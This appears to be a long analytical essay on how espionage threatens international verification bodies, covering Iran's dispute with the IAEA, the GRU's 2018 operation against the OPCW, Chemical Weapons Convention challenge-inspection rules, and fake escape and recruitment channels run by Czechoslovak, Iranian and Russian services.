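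The Jerusalem Post found public records of Grossi's visits to Israel in the collection, along with letters arranging routine consultations and some personal emails that may have been hacked. These are Israeli and pro-Israeli outlets, so their lack of alarm is not surprising. But the documents, as they describe them, show an ambassador asking for meetings, which is part of the job. To show collusion, Iran would need something like an inspection plan Grossi sent to Israel or an Israeli instruction he carried out.

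Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at a human rights group that focuses on Iran, doubted that the documents were genuine. He wrote on LinkedIn that Iran had released screenshots, which are harder to verify because they lack the original files' dates and other metadata, Iran International reported. Even if genuine, the documents would not prove the charge against Grossi.

Grossi answered that the Israeli material seemed to refer to the Soreq Nuclear Research Center, as Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reported. Because Soreq is under IAEA oversight, the agency and Israel have ordinary reasons to write to each other about it, and any such correspondence found by an Iranian spy would not by itself be evidence of a conspiracy. Grossi's remark also gave some support to Iran's claim that it had taken genuine material from Israel.

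Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, later made a different accusation, that Israel had spied on the agency. He said that the files contained photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family (Channel 8, *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). If Khatib was right, Grossi looks more like a target of Israeli intelligence than a collaborator, because a government has less need to spy on someone who is already helping it. In the same address, Khatib said that Iran had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli military sites from the files, and that the units had hit some of those sites.

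### Inspectors and bombs, June 2025 to November 2026

Iran's suspicions had affected inspections even before the war of June 2025. Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors from three European countries, as its agreement with the IAEA allows, and the IAEA complained of losing some of its most experienced people. In its June note, Iran said nobody could expect it to have full confidence in people from those states, and pointed out that 125 inspectors remained in the IAEA office that dealt with Iran. But it also described the withdrawal as a response to the three governments' conduct at the IAEA's Board, so the step looks at least partly like retaliation.

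The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported that the suspension would last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided certain conditions had been met.

In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, including its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels. The same day, Iran declared the agreement terminated, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

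Inspectors need those details to account for the material, which included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Someone choosing targets would want the same details. The United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June, sits on the Board that would receive them.

The dispute is sharpest over an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA has never visited. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 it offered to start by examining the plant's design elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. It also wanted to visit the plant later to confirm Iran's statement that the site had been attacked. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February,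 and inspections stopped once more.

Bushehr, a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel, has been the exception. Inspectors went there in June and September 2026, although Iran had reported four attacks on the site in March and April and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. Fear for the inspectors' safety therefore cannot be the whole reason for keeping them out elsewhere. Bushehr's location is well known, so a visit gives an attacker little help, which fits Iran's explanation. Allowing access to Bushehr fits equally well with a government that admits inspectors only where it has nothing to hide.

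In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million, and relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear programme, according to Gulf News' *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran mentioned the offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed that nobody should allow information about its programme to be "disclosed, misused or exploited". An inspector's knowledge, such as the number of cylinders in a tunnel at Isfahan, would be worth selling under such an offer.

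On 18 November Iran told other member states that the United States would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks. The next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran's fear is reasonable, and more concrete than Khrushchev's in 1963, because the country that might receive the information had already bombed the places in question. Even if Grossi is nobody's agent, he has to report to a Board on which the United States sits. The fear is also useful to a government that does not want to disclose where its uranium is. The agency has been unable to account for the stock since June 2025, and while inspectors are away, outsiders cannot tell how much of Iran's refusal is caution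 and how much is concealment.

### The car next to the OPCW

In October 2018, the Dutch defence ministry described a Russian operation against the OPCW that Dutch military intelligence had stopped six months earlier. Four Russians with diplomatic passports landed in Amsterdam on 10 April, and someone from the Russian embassy met them at the airport. They hired a car and, on 13 April, parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. An antenna in the boot, hidden under a coat, pointed at the building. The equipment could intercept Wi-Fi traffic and capture login details.

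Dutch officers intervened that day, putting the men on a plane to Russia and keeping their equipment. According to the ministry, the four worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. One had a receipt for a taxi ride from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport.

The OPCW was handling two investigations that concerned Russia. Its laboratories had been analysing the nerve agent used in Salisbury in March against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. It was also sending a team to Douma, in Syria, where the government, a Russian ally, was accused of a chemical attack. The OPCW had published a summary of the Salisbury results on 12 April, the day before the Dutch intervened, so the four men were probably not there just to learn the main result. As a member of the OPCW, Russia would receive much information officially, but the OPCW's network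 might also have contained the names of the laboratories that tested the samples, or of Syrians who had agreed to talk to the inspectors.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the men's visit a routine trip. His account is hard to reconcile with the antenna, the train tickets to Switzerland that the Dutch found, and the signs that the men had looked up the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute that tests samples for the OPCW.

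An American indictment published on the same day as the Dutch account alleges that the GRU sent teams abroad when remote hacking had failed or had not given enough access. It also alleges that two of the same men used a hotel's Wi-Fi in Lausanne in 2016 to get into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official.

Lavrov had also shown that a confidential laboratory result can mislead people who see it without the explanation. On 14 April 2018, the day after the four men left the Netherlands, he announced that Spiez had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the Salisbury samples. He said Russia had received the information confidentially. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a chemical related to BZ into a control sample to check the testing laboratories' work, and that the chemical had nothing to do with Salisbury. Lavrov may have misunderstood the result, or he may simply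 have found it useful.

### China asks for names

The UN human rights office in Geneva helps run the meetings of the UN Human Rights Council. It is not an arms-control body, but it receives people whose governments would like to silence them. In September 2012 a Chinese diplomat, citing security concerns, sent the office a list of people and asked whether they had applied to attend the Council's next session. An official replied that two of them had accreditation. One was Dolkun Isa, a leader of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. The Turkish news agency Anadolu published the emails in 2021.

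Emma Reilly, a human rights lawyer in the office, objected internally from 2013. She alleged that the office regularly confirmed names to China before meetings without telling the people concerned, that Chinese police then pressured their relatives, and that the practice continued long after her first complaints.

The office acknowledged part of this in a February 2017 statement, saying that China and other governments regularly asked whether particular delegates were coming. It said it never confirmed a name until formal accreditation was under way and it was sure there was no obvious security risk. It later said it had stopped confirming names in 2015, which Reilly disputes.

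Confirming a delegate's name even a few days before she speaks gives police time to visit her parents and have them telephone her in Geneva. The office may have seen little harm in early confirmation, because an activist who speaks at a public meeting becomes visible anyway. Its test does not cover the danger to families well, because an official in Switzerland would have trouble judging the danger to a family in Xinjiang. The delegate was best able to judge it, but nobody had asked her.

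The UN dismissed Reilly in November 2021 for speaking to the press and others without permission. She took her disputes with the UN to its internal tribunals, which decide whether it has treated its staff lawfully. They do not hear claims from activists or their relatives, so their judgments on Reilly's treatment could not settle whether the office had put anyone in danger.

### Matching the safeguard to the route

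A staff member who copies papers for a foreign government already has permission to read them, so encryption and locked doors do little to stop the theft. Compartmentalization limits what any one person can take, but analysts who see only part of a file are less likely to notice that two parts contradict each other. An agency can also record who opens each file and make small differences between copies so that a leaked copy can be traced to its reader.

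Stolen passwords are less useful to a team hacking from a car park if staff also need a physical key to log in, and the team cannot use Wi-Fi to reach computers that have no wireless connection. The IAEA keeps a separate network for sensitive material as a similar precaution, but this cannot protect notes that an inspector types up in a hotel. Dutch intelligence caught the Russians in The Hague. An international organisation has no counterintelligence service of its own on that scale and must rely on its host country, which may then learn a good deal about the organisation's weaknesses.

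None of this would have helped Dolkun Isa, because the official who confirmed his name was authorised to see it and sent it openly to a diplomat who had asked. The office needed a rule against answering such questions about any name on any list. If officials refuse only when the person is coming, the refusal reveals that the person is coming, just as a treaty body's follow-up question can reveal that it holds other evidence. The rule would need some exceptions, since the host country must know who is applying for a visa. In those cases the office could at least let the delegate know who had asked about her, so that she could decide whether to travel.

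## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention: rules written against abuse

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse. The negotiators knew that a government could use this right to spy, so they wrote rules against abuse into the treaty, years before the press reported what American agencies had done in Iraq. But no member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, so nobody knows how well the rules work.

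Challenge inspections are mainly meant to find weapons that a state has not declared, so the negotiators could not prevent abuse by limiting them to declared sites. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets members request an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control, including missile bases, military laboratories and private factories. A sample from a factory pipe could help a competitor work out how a company makes its best-selling product. A government seeking such trade secrets would ask for much the same access as one that sincerely suspected the factory.

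The rules have to balance the risk that the OPCW inspects a state that has done nothing wrong and exposes its lawful secrets against the risk that it leaves a guilty state uninspected. Most of the rules reduce one of these risks but increase the other.

### How a suspicion becomes a request

Only member states can request a challenge inspection, so an insider has to persuade a government first. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) contains the proceedings of a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. In it, a worker at a chemical complex tells an American pediatrician that one of the plants is making gas weapons, and the doctor calls the State Department when she gets home. The US government also has an intercepted telephone call and infrared images of unusual night-time work at the complex, and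 decides to make an accusation.

This arrangement gives the worker some protection, because the OPCW need never learn that he exists. It also lets a government with its own interests decide whether anyone acts on his report.

Members "should" try to settle their doubts by consultation before they request an inspection, but the workshop's summary describes this as advice, not a legal duty. A state can also ask the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to put its questions to the accused state, which has ten days to answer. According to the summary, many governments would see a request made without prior private talks as a "slap in the face". But asking first warns a violator, who can then remove the evidence. The negotiators left the choice to the accuser, accepting some needless inspections so that a violator would not always get a warning.

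The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the detailed rules. The request must name the accused state and the point of entry, usually an airport, and give the size and type of the site. It must also explain which provisions the state may have broken and how, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of evidence, though, and the accuser need not reveal its sources. This protects informants but makes it harder to tell an invented suspicion from one based on a secret source.

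The accusing state can withhold the exact location at first, but must supply it in time for the OPCW to notify the accused state 12 hours before the inspectors land.

### The vote to stop an inspection

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request for it, but only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention" and three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to stop the inspection. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away.

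The inspection also goes ahead if the council fails to meet in time. According to Tucker's summary, many representatives worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not get instructions from their governments fast enough. They may also have to vote before they know which site the accuser wants inspected, so they would have little chance of noticing if the suspected chemical plant stood next to a new radar.

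The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty reverses the default by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. The council has 96 hours to decide. If 20 members favoured an inspection, 20 opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the test ban treaty. Governments that want to avoid offending either side tend to abstain, so the default could decide many close cases.

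The difference is partly due to what each treaty bans. The test ban treaty's council can look at seismic records before it votes, whereas no monitoring network can detect a laboratory making nerve agent. Inspectors looking for a nuclear test may also search up to 1,000 square kilometres for weeks, which would give a spy much more to see. But requiring approval lets a guilty state keep inspectors out if 22 of the council's 51 members oppose the inspection or abstain.

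### Five days between notice and entry

Suppose the OPCW notifies a government at 8 p.m. on Sunday and the inspectors land at 8 a.m. on Monday, the shortest notice the treaty permits. By 8 p.m. on Monday, the government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site by 8 p.m. on Tuesday. If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the government's version applies. The government can therefore keep the inspectors outside until 8 p.m. on Friday, 108 hours after they landed and five days after the notice, though it has to open declared chemical sites sooner.

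The government's version of the boundary must include the whole area the accuser asked for, but it can be larger. A wider boundary keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait. It also gives a violator more places to hide whatever it has moved. Tucker's summary warned of a "needle in the haystack" problem for inspectors who do not know which building to search.

While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits, take air and soil samples in a strip around the boundary, and ask to look inside departing lorries. They have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. During a trial inspection of a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large lorries carrying drums. An employee could have taken incriminating papers home in his car.

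The five-day delay gives a lawful site time to cover its secrets, but it also gives a violator time to remove evidence. How much the delay helps a violator depends on what it has to hide. One person can clear a laboratory bench in an afternoon, but removing a production line and the residues in its pipes and drains is much harder. Iran had more than three years to alter the building at Parchin between the IAEA's request and Amano's visit.

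Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours, counting nights, unless the inspected state agrees to more.

### Managed access at an invented factory

AChemical complex might make pesticides and, in one building, mix a secret missile fuel, while another state suspects it of making nerve agent. Before the inspectors enter, the staff could clear papers from desks, log off the computers and cover the fuel mixers and gauges. If the inspectors ask about a covered machine, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might lift part of the cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. A lone inspector sees less than a team of ten would, but the others then have to rely on that inspector's judgement.

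The complex also has 40 storerooms, several of them full of missile parts. The host can ask the inspectors to choose a limited number, say eight, and open only those. If ten of the 40 rooms contain shells filled with nerve agent, the inspectors have about a 92 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten. If all the shells are in a single room, the chance is only 20 per cent. Random selection works much better against a large stockpile than a small one, and it works only if the host cannot move the shells after the inspectors announce their choice.

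A full analysis of residue from a drain could reveal what is in the missile fuel. The host can therefore limit the analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. This keeps the fuel's composition secret, but the inspectors would miss a poison that is not on the lists.

A government may not use managed access to conceal a violation, but inspectors have no power to remove a cover the government has put in place. They can only report how much access they got, and the Executive Council decides what a refusal means. A refusal can be ambiguous, as Iran's was over its explosives modelling.

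Other rules limit what the inspectors can collect. No citizen of the accusing state may serve on the team. The inspectors must not look for unrelated information, and must not keep any that they collect by accident. The host can examine their equipment when they land, which could take four to six hours. Such a check would have given the Iraqis a chance to examine the American camera relay in Iraq, though checking makes and model numbers might not have exposed the antennas inside it.

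UNSCOM recorded Iraqi radio traffic, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the host may have better opportunities to eavesdrop than the inspectors do, because it is likely to assign the radio frequencies that the inspectors use among themselves. Tucker's summary advised teams without encrypted radios to use call signs and code words.

### The accuser's observer

The accusing state may send an observer, who can be one of its own citizens. In the workshop's invented case, the observer is a chemist from the US Department of Defense. He may communicate with his embassy throughout the inspection, and the inspectors must keep him informed of their findings. He works for his own government and does not have the inspectors' duty to protect the host's confidential information.

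The observer's presence makes a clean result more credible, because the accuser's own expert has watched the inspection. He can also help protect intelligence. The written request goes to 41 governments and is likely to leak, so the accuser can keep it vague and have the observer give the inspectors the details in confidence. But he also receives information, contrary to the one-way rule that Amorim's panel recommended after Iraq.

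The host can refuse to admit the observer, though the final report will record the refusal. If it accepts him, it still controls what he sees. In a British mock inspection, the person playing the observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. In response, he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Confining him had contained the spying, but it also made the hosts look to outsiders as if they had something to hide.

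### What the trial inspections found

Governments began testing the procedure before they had finished negotiating it. In June 1992 Spain submitted a report on a trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that drafted the treaty. According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trials by 2002.

Britain's trials at government sites concentrated on protecting national security and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host limited the access and prepared carefully. He advised hosts to be open about everything else, because inspectors were then more likely to believe them. But inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, and felt they were being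 led.

American military sites, by contrast, gave some of the worst opening briefings, because the hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible. Chemical companies gave some of the best briefings, during routine inspections. They had more practice, and they may also have had a clearer idea of which of their secrets mattered.

The trials are better evidence that a host can protect its secrets than that inspectors can detect a violation. A host with no illegal weapons can be flexible about which rooms it opens. The teams had only about ten people, while the workshop's hypothetical case called for 30. A larger team would be harder to escort and would see more.

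### The penalty for abuse

After the inspection, the host sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The detailed evidence stays in the OPCW's files, which are also a target for spies, as the Russian operation of 2018 showed. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

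If the council finds abuse, it must examine whether the state that requested the inspection should pay any of the costs. A large intelligence service could easily afford the cost of a three-and-a-half-day inspection of a rival's missile base. Under the test ban treaty, the council can also suspend an abuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

Abuse would be hard to prove under either treaty, because an accuser can have both a sincere suspicion and an ulterior motive. A heavier penalty would deter some spies but also honest accusers, who cannot be sure what the inspectors will find.

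### Why nobody has asked

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had yet requested a challenge inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still described the right to request one as unused, but recommended it as a precedent for inspecting secret AI projects.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay. In a speech that January, the American official John Bolton complained that some members wrongly treated the whole challenge inspection procedure as an abuse of political power.

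One explanation is fear of retaliation, since a government that sends inspectors to a rival's military laboratory can expect a request to visit one of its own. But if Walker was right that a host can safely give some access to any building, retaliation should be bearable. Governments may doubt that the British experience with friendly inspectors would apply to a hostile observer, or they may fear the disruption and publicity more than the loss of secrets.

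Governments are also reluctant to reveal intelligence. A government can keep its request vague, but inspectors may then waste their 84 hours on the wrong buildings. More precise details improve the inspectors' chances of searching the right ones but increase the danger to whoever supplied the information.

An inspection can also find nothing even when the accusation is true, and the violator can then cite the inspectors' report as proof of innocence. Five European governments faced this risk when they announced on 14 February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, the former OPCW official Marc-Michael Blum said that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the toxin and that its staff could easily remove the traces before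 inspectors arrived. Epibatidine is also not on the treaty's lists, so a yes-or-no analysis limited to listed chemicals would not reveal it.

The five governments chose to send Russia questions through the Executive Council. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* linked the questions to Navalny's poisoning. The governments submitted the request on 5 March, and Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the council about the matter again in May. The questions put Russia's answer on record without the risk of an inspection that found nothing, but they let Russia respond without giving inspectors access to any site.

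*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) offers another explanation, that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which Russia supported, fits this explanation. But nobody has requested an inspection of an unprotected state either, so we cannot tell from the record whether protection is the reason. A patron cannot veto an inspection on its own, because stopping one takes 31 votes. It can put pressure on the accuser, and a patron with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council can block any punishment there.

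*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have asked for an inspection instead of bombing Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after the chemical attack in Douma. It questioned one target in particular. Inspectors could have tested the evidence about that site, but an inspection could not have provided the quick punishment that bombing did.

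Governments have also found easier ways to involve the OPCW, which has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. Britain invited it to examine the poisoning in Salisbury, so nobody had to demand entry to a Russian site. Such a mission can identify the poison but is much less likely to find out who made it.

### Out of practice

The workshop's participants wanted one or two challenge inspections a year, so that governments would come to see them as normal. After almost three decades without any, the first request will look like a serious accusation, however politely the requesting state words it.

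Many members have also neglected to prepare for inspections. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. A quarter had not provided for the two-year visas that inspectors should receive. An accused government could use a missing visa to delay a team without openly refusing it entry.

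Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. A state may ask the OPCW in advance whether it can carry out an inspection immediately, and the OPCW might now say that it cannot.

Trial inspections can keep inspectors in practice, but they cannot show what the Executive Council would consider abusive, or whether governments would believe a report of no violation at a site where much of the equipment was shrouded. The workshop discussed whether a member should request an inspection just to test the procedure. But members must refrain from unfounded requests, so a request made without real suspicion might be the first that the council stops as abusive.

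## Fake channels that identify disloyal people: Czechoslovakia, Iran and Russia

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an insider has to find a government willing to act on a report before inspectors can investigate it, and a security service could pose as that government. In 1948, Czechoslovak state security used a man in US Army uniform to deceive people who wanted to escape the new Communist government. Some of them believed they had reached the Americans when they were still in Czechoslovakia, and they told him what they thought of the regime and which of their friends could be trusted.

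They had used a fake channel set up to collect the names of disloyal people. Two sets of websites, both more recent, seem to have worked the same way. Researchers attributed one to Iran and the other to Russia, though neither attribution is certain.

### The American post inside Czechoslovakia

The Communist Party took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and gave its security services complete freedom to act. The civilian service, the StB, followed its Soviet teachers' example and set up fake resistance groups to attract opponents, according to *KAMEN*, a study by the historian Lukes for the CIA's journal.

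Operation Kámen, whose name means "stone" or "border marker", copied a Soviet trick from before the Second World War. An StB agent visited someone who had reason to fear arrest and claimed to be from the Counter Intelligence Corps, an American military intelligence service. He said the Americans knew the person would soon be arrested, and he offered a safe route into the American zone of Germany. The StB was arresting people in waves at the time, so the warning was easy to believe and sometimes true.

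StB agents posing as resistance members took the victims to the border region. Another man, supposedly a smuggler or a bribed official, led them through the woods at night for a fee. They came to a brightly lit building where StB agents posed as German border police outside and an American officer inside. The building stood several kilometres short of the real border, according to Radio Prague International's *Key StB agent who masterminded 'fake' border posts dies aged 92*.

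The officer asked who had helped them, who knew about the escape and which friends in Prague the Americans could contact. History News Network's *Soviet-era ruse tricked 'escapees'* adds that he had people write down all their contacts at home. They had good reason to answer fully, because they thought they were applying for asylum and were out of reach of the Czechoslovak police.

In some cases the officer then gave the victims a copy of their signed statement and sent them on alone to a second American post. Czechoslovak border guards arrested them on the way, while they were carrying this proof of their guilt. Most blamed themselves for getting lost in the dark, and some were convinced that the guards had kidnapped them from German soil. In other cases the officer told the victims that the United States had refused them asylum, and handed them over.

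### Who went through it

The first documented victims were Jan Prosvic, an engineer who had co-founded a household appliance manufacturer, and his wife Jirina. She flatly refused the agent's offer, and her husband was also reluctant. The agent later testified that he had kept trying "since I knew I would earn a lot of money". Three visits and a series of anonymous telephone calls changed their minds.

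On the night of 23 April 1948 they reached the post with their two daughters. The supposed American gave the girls Swiss chocolate and questioned Prosvic about the anti-Communist underground, of which he knew nothing. The supposed American then drew a revolver and sent the family back. The state confiscated their flat and villa, although the villa belonged to Mrs Prosvic, whom the court had found innocent. One of the country's top three Communist leaders bought the villa the following year.

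StB inspectors later discovered that their colleagues had chosen some victims because of their property and practically forced others to accept the offer of escape. The operation therefore created some of the disloyalty it uncovered. Prosvic would probably have stayed at home if the StB had left him alone.

Oldrich Malac was a more obvious target. He had worked for Czechoslovak intelligence during the war, had lived in the United States, and had just lost his job at the Interior Ministry. At the last stop before the border, his wife begged him to turn back, saying it was a trap, but he thought it was too late. Inside the post, he noticed that the German guards were not native speakers and that the American officer spoke English like someone who had learned it among sailors. The typewriter was a Czechoslovak model whose keyboard would have confused an American. Malac refused to answer questions,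 but the StB had already caught him trying to escape, and he received 15 years' hard labour.

Marie Sterbova and her daughter Vlasta never realised they were being deceived. In June 1950, Mrs Sterbova filled in the officer's badly misspelled questionnaire, identifying a soldier who opposed the regime. She also wrote to a relative that she was safe in Germany and urged him to join the resistance. Vlasta supplied more names. Mrs Sterbova died in prison in December 1951.

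The StB often used Kámen against military officers who had fought in Britain during the war. Major Josef Hnatek, a veteran of the Battle of Britain, brought his brother and a friend with him. A military court sentenced him to death, but he got the sentence reduced to a prison term on appeal. A 20-year-old woman called Bozena, who had been dating an American embassy official, invited seven friends to join her escape. The whole group was found shot dead in the woods several days later. Lukes thinks they most likely realised what was happening and tried to run. He relies here on the official's unpublished memoirs.

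Lukes gives no total for the victims of Kámen, but he does give figures for Svetlana, another StB operation. In Svetlana, agents took over part of the real resistance by merging it with an invented group that issued its own membership cards. The StB arrested close to 500 people who had joined. Courts sentenced 16 people to death and 20 to life in prison, and sent nearly 300 others to prison. Many of the victims never realised who ran the group.

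Lukes calls Kámen a "fiendishly clever scheme" but concludes that the StB wasted its potential for intelligence work, because the service was more interested in destroying class enemies than in learning what the Americans were doing. Most of the victims could have told the StB little about American activities anyway.

### A warning that pointed to its source

The American government learned about Kámen within weeks from Stanislav Liska, the police chief who guided the Prosvics to the false post. The StB had recruited him without knowing he already belonged to an American intelligence network. On 15 June 1948, the American embassy sent the Czechoslovak government a protest describing the uniforms, the flag, the portraits of two presidents and the whiskey bottle on the desk.

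Prague denied everything and blamed an "unreliable informer". But such an exact description of the room could only have come from one of the few people who had been inside. The StB arrested Liska that December and released him after five months for lack of evidence. He fled to Germany in August 1949, where he ran into Prosvic in a refugee camp. Prosvic, who had escaped from a labour camp, reported Liska to the Americans as a Communist spy.

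The embassy could have protected Liska better with a vaguer protest, but the Czechoslovak government would have found that easier to dismiss. Either way, a diplomatic note did little to help people in Prague whom the StB might approach next. Kámen continued for another three years, until Radio Free Europe, an American-backed station, broadcast a warning about it on 31 August 1951.

### Israeli recruiters who may have been Iranian

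In August, Rozmann, Koksal and Bock of Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, described a network of more than 35 fake recruitment websites (*I Spy With My Little Eye*, 2024). The sites were mostly in Persian and posed as Israeli personnel firms with names such as VIP Human Solutions and Optima HR. They displayed Israeli flags and city landmarks.

They invited applications from "employees and officers of Iran's intelligence and security organizations", particularly those with cyber experience. Some earlier sites in Arabic sought people from the Syrian security services and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran. Applicants had to give their name, date of birth, email and home addresses, education and work history. The sites promised excellent pay and told visitors that "our duty is to protect your privacy". Accounts on X and on Virasty, an Iranian social network, posted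 links to the sites.

Mandiant dated the activity from 2017 to at least March 2024, and had "high confidence" that someone ran it for the Iranian government. It based this on the operators' methods, the sites' themes and the people targeted. It also found a weak overlap with APT42, a hacking group thought to work for the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But Ben Read, Mandiant's head of cyber espionage analysis, considered the operators a separate group because they used different servers and domains, according to CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers using social media, job recruitment sites to lure Israeli spies*.

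Much of this evidence would fit a genuine Israeli operation equally well. An Israeli recruiter who wanted Iranian officers would also write in Persian and might well display an Israeli flag. Mandiant noted that a user name on one site contained the Persian name Milad, but an Israeli service would also have good reason to give its invented recruiters Persian names.

The sites' poor quality seemed a better clue. Rawnsley had earlier investigated 16 of them for The Daily Beast, and the intelligence experts he consulted called them crude fakes with no plausible connection to Israel's spy services. Amin Sabeti, who runs a cybersecurity group focused on Iran, suspected an Iranian trap. Rawnsley could not establish who was behind the sites.

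On 7 March 2025, Google added a note to the Mandiant report saying that it was reviewing the assessments "in light of new evidence". The note does not describe the evidence or say which conclusions it affects. Until Google explains, it is unclear whether Iran was responsible for the sites.

A campaign called Blue Message is another reason for doubt. Its website called it a recruitment centre for "esteemed personnel and employees of Iranian security and intelligence agencies", almost the same words that VIP Human Solutions had used. Poulson's *Digital fragments unveil online campaign to flip Iranian nuclear scientists* links Blue Message to Israel. During the war of June 2025, Blue Message's X account told volunteers that they could use the official contact form of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Google's records show that one advertiser placed an advertisement leading to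 a Blue Message form and another linking to the Mossad's website.

Blue Message was probably Israeli, because an Iranian service trying to catch traitors would have little reason to send them to the real Mossad. Several people on X had nonetheless dismissed it as an Iranian trap. If Israel was willing to recruit so openly, the experts' main reason for ruling it out as the operator of the older sites is much weaker. The similar wording does not prove that Blue Message and the older sites had the same operator, however, because either side could have copied the other.

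An Iranian officer looking at one of these pages at home would have had much less evidence than Mandiant, which could examine several years of registration records and server data. Blue Message's later form might have reassured him somewhat, since it asked only for an anonymous email address. But its earlier website had asked members of the security services to upload their biographies, and a well-designed trap could also begin with modest questions.

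Nobody outside the operation knows how many people applied through the older sites, as Arab News' *Iran operated fake human-resources firm to root out unfriendly spies, researchers say* also reports. Read reasoned that since the sites had run for seven years, "presumably they're having some success". That is possible, but the sites were cheap, and an agency can run a cheap project for years with few results.

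### Copies of the CIA and a surrender hotline

*Russian Intelligence Service-backed Campaigns Impersonate the CIA to Target Ukraine Sympathizers*, by the security company Silent Push, describes websites that copied real channels much more closely. They imitated the CIA; the Russian Volunteer Corps and the Freedom of Russia Legion, two armed groups of Russian citizens fighting for Ukraine; and "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian military intelligence hotline for Russian soldiers who want to surrender.

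The false Volunteer Corps site asked applicants about their citizenship, military experience, political views, health and bad habits, and why they wanted to join. It collected the answers on a Google Form, which would not have looked odd because the real Legion used Google Forms too. On one false Legion site, only the button for combat volunteers led to a false form. The button for supporters who could not fight led to the Legion's genuine form, so a cautious visitor who tried it first would have found nothing wrong.

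The false CIA site was the closest to a reporting channel. It had a working form for people who wanted to pass on information, and gave a reference number to anyone who submitted it.

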